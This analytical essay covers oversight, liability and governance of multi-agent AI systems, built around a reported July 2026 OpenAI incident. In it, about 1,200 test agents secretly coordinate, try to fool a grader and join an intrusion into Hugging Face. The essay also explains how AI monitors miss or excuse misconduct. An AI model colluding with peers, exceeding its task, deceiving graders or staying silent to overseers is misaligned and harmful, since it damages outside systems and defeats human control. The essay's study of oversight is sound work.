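| How she intervenes | Retrains, replaces or stops the agent | Closes a channel, removes a permission or adds a checker | Pauses or shrinks the whole group |
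| What she may miss | Harm made up of harmless-looking steps | Channels that nobody knew about | Which agents caused the harm, and why |

Shen and colleagues' consultancies wrote harmful plans even though their model behaved well on its own, which is one reason to look beyond single agents. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 provides a real case for comparing all three objects of oversight.

### The July 2026 incident

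OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task in its own closed environment. To pass, an agent had to use one particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI intended the agents to have no contact with the internet or each other.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did instead. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to OpenAI for six days. The three used AI to help them review about 1,300 transcripts. About 1,200 agents had found one another through a shared service for installing software, and they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined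 an intrusion into Hugging Face.

Most of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had tasks that nobody could complete as intended. They soon worked out how to calculate the flags. But they believed a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw, so they set out to fool the grader and hoped to find information about it at Hugging Face. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

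The agents divided the work. About ten hours after the message board began, the agent that had started it met another with the same task and a much larger budget, and gave it its notes. The second agent split the work into projects and assigned them to others. It sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and nine agents in a random sample of 30 had received work that originated with it. Some agents became recruiters. They looked for agents near the end of their budgets and persuaded them to run experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own tasks. During the intrusion, agents specialised in separate "lanes", and a few coordinated the rest.

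Nobody had given the agents rules for coordinating, but they developed some within days. An agent could own a shared file, post HOLD to stop others from changing it, or VETO a proposal. In one case, an owner stopped responding and the file it owned disappeared. Another agent looked up how others had handled a similar absence, announced a countdown, received no veto and uploaded a replacement. When the owner returned, it thanked the other agent and left the replacement in place.

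Other cases went less well. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes before going ahead, and another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a HOLD. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys and sent 429 signed messages, though one seems to have acted on a signature without checking it. Agents could break any of these rules and face little more than complaints from other agents, but they often followed them anyway.

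Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the intrusion, over 90% took part. Many recognised that the intrusion was outside their task. One reasoned, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." METR describes one agent that judged the activity malicious and stayed out, and another that took part but avoided actions that could have shut down Hugging Face's machines. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for data, another that had probably joined the intrusion vetoed this as manipulating a person, and the first obeyed.

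No agent tried to alert a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought that reporting wasn't their job or saw no way to do it, and others posted to the message board instead.

This account has limits. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential material, and the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. METR also relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse the transcripts.

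### What could each kind of oversight have caught?

The agents were very open in their reasoning, the text a model writes to itself before it acts. In its technical report, OpenAI claims that the monitor it now runs over agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion. It also claims that, in preliminary tests, a model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These claims are plausible, but OpenAI is judging its own safeguards, and it expanded the monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for. METR's investigation did not include checking these claims.

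Even a poor monitor gets many chances when hundreds of agents misbehave. Suppose it notices only 1% of agents that join an intrusion. If its misses are independent, the chance that it notices at least one of 700 is

1 − 0.99^700 ≈ 99.9%

But suppose another 29,000 agents are doing nothing wrong, and the monitor flags 0.1% of them by mistake. It would raise about 29 false alarms and 7 true ones. Someone who investigates each alarm separately could easily dismiss all 36. She is much more likely to act if she compares the flagged agents and notices that seven mention the same message board. The monitor's misses may also be correlated, since copies of one model may all leave the same thing out of their reasoning.

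A language model used as a monitor may also be too lenient. The agents that analysed transcripts for METR often took on the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One reported a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. A second thought the first had perhaps made the act sound too serious, because the other agents on the message board had approved the act.

Someone overseeing the roles and channels would have had a different problem, because on paper there were no channels between the agents. A check of the design would have shown thousands of isolated workers and a service for installing software. A look at what the service contained would have been more useful, and people at OpenAI did get several looks. OpenAI gives this sequence:

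- On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note on the service asking other agents for a missing file.
- Around 26 May, an internal team observed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a message board used in the same kind of cyber test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 4 July, the agents' traffic brought the service down. OpenAI replaced it, which wiped the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July.
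- On 8 July, agents started a new board on the replacement.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. People had found the channel, but according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response did not realise that the board existed or how much it mattered. OpenAI's human organisation seems to have had the same weakness as the office that paid a forged invoice, in that different people each knew something but apparently nobody was responsible for putting it together. The company now plans to specify which teams must respond to such signs and who may stop a run.

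A simple measure of the collective, the number of supposedly isolated agents exchanging messages, would also have worked in July. That number should have been zero, but three hours after the first message on the main board, and about two days before the intrusion began, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. OpenAI intends to make unauthorised coordination between agents a trigger for escalation.

That measure would be useless in a business whose agents are supposed to talk to each other. An overseer there could watch for agents with unrelated tasks that suddenly turn to the same target. On 11 July, the share of the board's agents involved in the intrusion rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. This would have been a clear signal, but only after the intrusion had started.

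The overseer could also give each agent a way to report problems and an explicit duty to use it. A single report from any of the 1,200 agents on the board might have been enough to alert her. But many of these agents went out of their way to help their peers, so she would need to test whether they would report each other.

### Agents, training or setting?

The incident at first seems to be good evidence that organisation comes from individual agents. Nobody assigned the roles or wrote the conventions, and we can name the agent that started the main board and the one that took over its projects.

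Yet those particular agents seem to have been replaceable. Other agents had started a different board about five hours earlier. Two agents apparently invented personal mailboxes independently, and the earlier mailbox never received a message. All eleven agents identified as the intrusion's main coordinators stopped running early on 12 July, and activity then fell sharply. The drop may not show that the coordinators mattered, because many ordinary participants stopped at the same moment and the intrusion had produced little of use about the grader.

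Shared training is a better candidate. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. This doesn't show that the model was more prone to join than GPT-5.6 Sol, because neither report includes the number of agents of each kind that OpenAI launched. OpenAI found that agents had sometimes used improvised channels during training, even without the official collaboration tool, and that training had reinforced the habit. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply.

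The setting mattered as well. No OpenAI model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Agents that are allowed more reasoning could also be more likely to join the board. When OpenAI ran models with the software and instructions from its products instead of those it uses for research tests, their tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by a factor of up to 100 or more. This half of a substitution test is preliminary, comes from the company itself, and doesn't separate the effect of the software from that of the instructions.

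OpenAI also carried out a kind of substitution by accident when it replaced the service on 6 July. The replacement removed all the messages, and the tests that began the next day used new agents. A board was running again within two days, so neither the old records nor the old participants were necessary. The type of model and the shared service remained. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of the service. New participants can evidently use old records to continue a project, even if a project can start without such records.

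The most plausible explanation is that training gave the agents a common disposition, and the setting gave them a motive and a channel. This gives some support to explaining coordination without reference to particular individuals. But to explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face when they already had the flags, we have to mention their false belief about the grader. An individualist can fairly point out that no list of roles and channels contains that belief. The belief was very common, though. An automated analysis of a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it.

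To separate the effects of training from those of the setting, researchers would have to give a model without this training the same impossible tasks and the same service, and give the research model only tasks it can solve. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to establish whether such behaviour stems from specific training runs and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause.

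### When nobody in particular is to blame

It is hard to say who was responsible for the intrusion. The researchers who started the test didn't intend it, and the people who wrote the tasks included impossible ones by accident. The on-call staff who let an earlier run continue may have made a reasonable decision given what they knew. Each contributed, but it seems unfair to blame any of them for the whole intrusion.

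In the interview with Franklin and Rachman, List discusses responsibility gaps, in which a corporation or an AI system causes harm that nobody can trace to what particular people did or failed to do. He asks whether we should treat such harm like an avalanche, for which nobody is liable, or find a way to close the gap.

A gap in responsibility can arise even when every member of a group does its job. When the office's panel votes separately on three premises, it can pay an invoice that all three agents would have refused. If the payee is a fraud, each agent's record shows that it judged the payment wrong, and no one can blame the procedure that combined their votes.

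Under existing law, a human organisation such as a company may have to compensate victims even if none of its employees, managers or board members is individually liable, and List notes that some jurisdictions have extended this to criminal liability. Liability gives the company a reason to change arrangements that no single employee could change. Suppose better monitoring would cost a company $2 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $50 million harm to outsiders from 10% to 2%. The monitoring would prevent $4 million of expected harm each year, but the company would save money by buying it only if it had to pay for that harm.

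One objection to corporate liability is that the cost may fall on shareholders and staff who did nothing wrong, while a careless manager escapes personal liability. This is a good reason to keep individual liability for people who were at fault, but a weaker reason to drop corporate liability, because the victim, who also did nothing wrong, would then bear the whole cost.

Corporate liability for the July incident wouldn't depend on whether the swarm was a group agent. OpenAI trained the models, ran the tests and had warnings, and it is a legal person with assets that could pay compensation. The remaining gap is over which individuals to blame. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face went to law enforcement before it knew who was behind the intrusion. Hugging Face's chief executive later said he strongly believed OpenAI had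 no malicious intent. A lack of intent usually matters more to a criminal charge than to a claim for compensation.

### What could a sanction take from a swarm?

A court can take a corporation's assets, but List asks what it could take from an AI system. The July agents owned nothing, but they had a remaining budget, access to the shared service, stored records and some chance of a passing score.

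OpenAI eventually took most of this away by disabling 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, removing 22 administrator accounts that they had created, and locking away the research model. These measures prevent further harm, as a platform does when it bans a program that submits false invoices. But they can't have deterred the agents, which had no warning.

A threat to their own scores might have influenced some of the agents. One had proposed an experiment to learn about the grader, but dropped its own attempt when it estimated its risk of failing the task at over 10%. Such a threat would have had little effect on others, who accepted almost certain failure to help the group. They often believed they had already ruined their scores by seeing the flag too early, and recruiters used this as an argument.

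An overseer could threaten the group instead, for example by failing every agent in a test if any two of them communicate. Each agent would then have a reason to discourage the others from communicating, but also a reason to help hide it if they did. The penalty would also punish the agent that stayed out of the intrusion. A fine on the company is easier to justify, and its effect is easier to predict because we know companies want to keep their money.

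### Developers and operators

In July, OpenAI both trained the models and ran them, but the developer and the operator are often different firms. Suppose a delivery company rents 200 copies of a model and gives them a shared folder, which they use to plan how to break into a competitor's booking system.

The delivery company chose the tasks and permissions, and it could have read the folder. It could not retrain the model or find out whether other customers' agents had done the same thing. The developer could do both, but it doesn't know how each customer has set up its agents.

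It also matters who can pay. If the harm is $5 million and the delivery company has only $200,000, the victim recovers at most 4% of the loss from the operator. Such an operator has little reason to guard against losses larger than its assets. But if the developer always had to pay, operators would have little reason to be careful. Dividing liability between the two therefore seems better than putting all of it on either.

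Evidence from substitution could help a court divide the loss between developer and operator. The developer should probably bear more of it if copies of this model plan break-ins under many different operators, and the operator should if several different models do so in this company's setup. The July incident suggests that both will often have contributed. A developer in OpenAI's position might argue that its standard instructions make such attacks far rarer, so an operator who removes those instructions takes on the risk. That argument would be fair only if the developer had told operators what the instructions prevented.

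### Harm that crosses company boundaries

Corporate liability needs a corporation that answers for the whole group, and sometimes there isn't one. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three tiers by how much common governance the agents have:

- Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent.
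- Under federated governance, several organisations place agents in a shared environment under agreed rules, and none of them controls the whole.
- In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure that has no central authority.

Reid and colleagues argue that the tier determines which controls are available and who can use them, and that some failures are beyond any single organisation's controls. They identify who could act on each risk and describe where nobody can, but leave policy recommendations to others.

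Suppose the purchasing agents of 20 firms on one marketplace each start paying a few days late, and together they drive a small supplier into bankruptcy. No firm's delay would have done this alone. Lawmakers could make the marketplace liable, since it sets the common rules. They could also make all 20 firms pay equally into a compensation fund. This would better protect the supplier, but a firm whose agent caused another $100,000 of harm would pay only $5,000 of it, so each firm would still have only a weak reason to restrain its own agent.

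A system can also move from one tier to another without anyone deciding to move it. OpenAI governed every agent in its July tests, but within days some were acting on other companies' systems, where OpenAI couldn't see everything they did or set the rules. An overseer who chose her controls for the first tier would have been unprepared.

The EU's AI Act mostly deals with one system or model at a time. It places duties on firms that provide or deploy an AI system, and further duties, such as testing and reporting serious incidents, on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. If a firm sells a team of agents as one product, the Act could probably treat the team as one system, but agents from different firms that begin to work together have no common provider. Under the accompanying code of practice, developers should consider whether a model tends to collude with other AI systems,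 but this treats collusion as a property of the model. The Act also exempts most research and testing of models not yet on the market, so much of the July activity might have fallen outside it even in Europe.

Tomašev and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that safety work should not concentrate on single systems, because general intelligence may first appear in groups of agents that individually lack it. They propose placing agents in "sandbox economies", closed or partly closed markets in which designers set the rules of exchange, keep auditable records, track reputations and oversee the market as a whole. The July incident supports their concern, since METR thinks the agents together reached some milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The incident also shows that the remedy would be hard to carry out, because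 OpenAI had intended its test environment to be closed too. Designers would have to keep checking which agents are in contact, including those meant to be kept apart.
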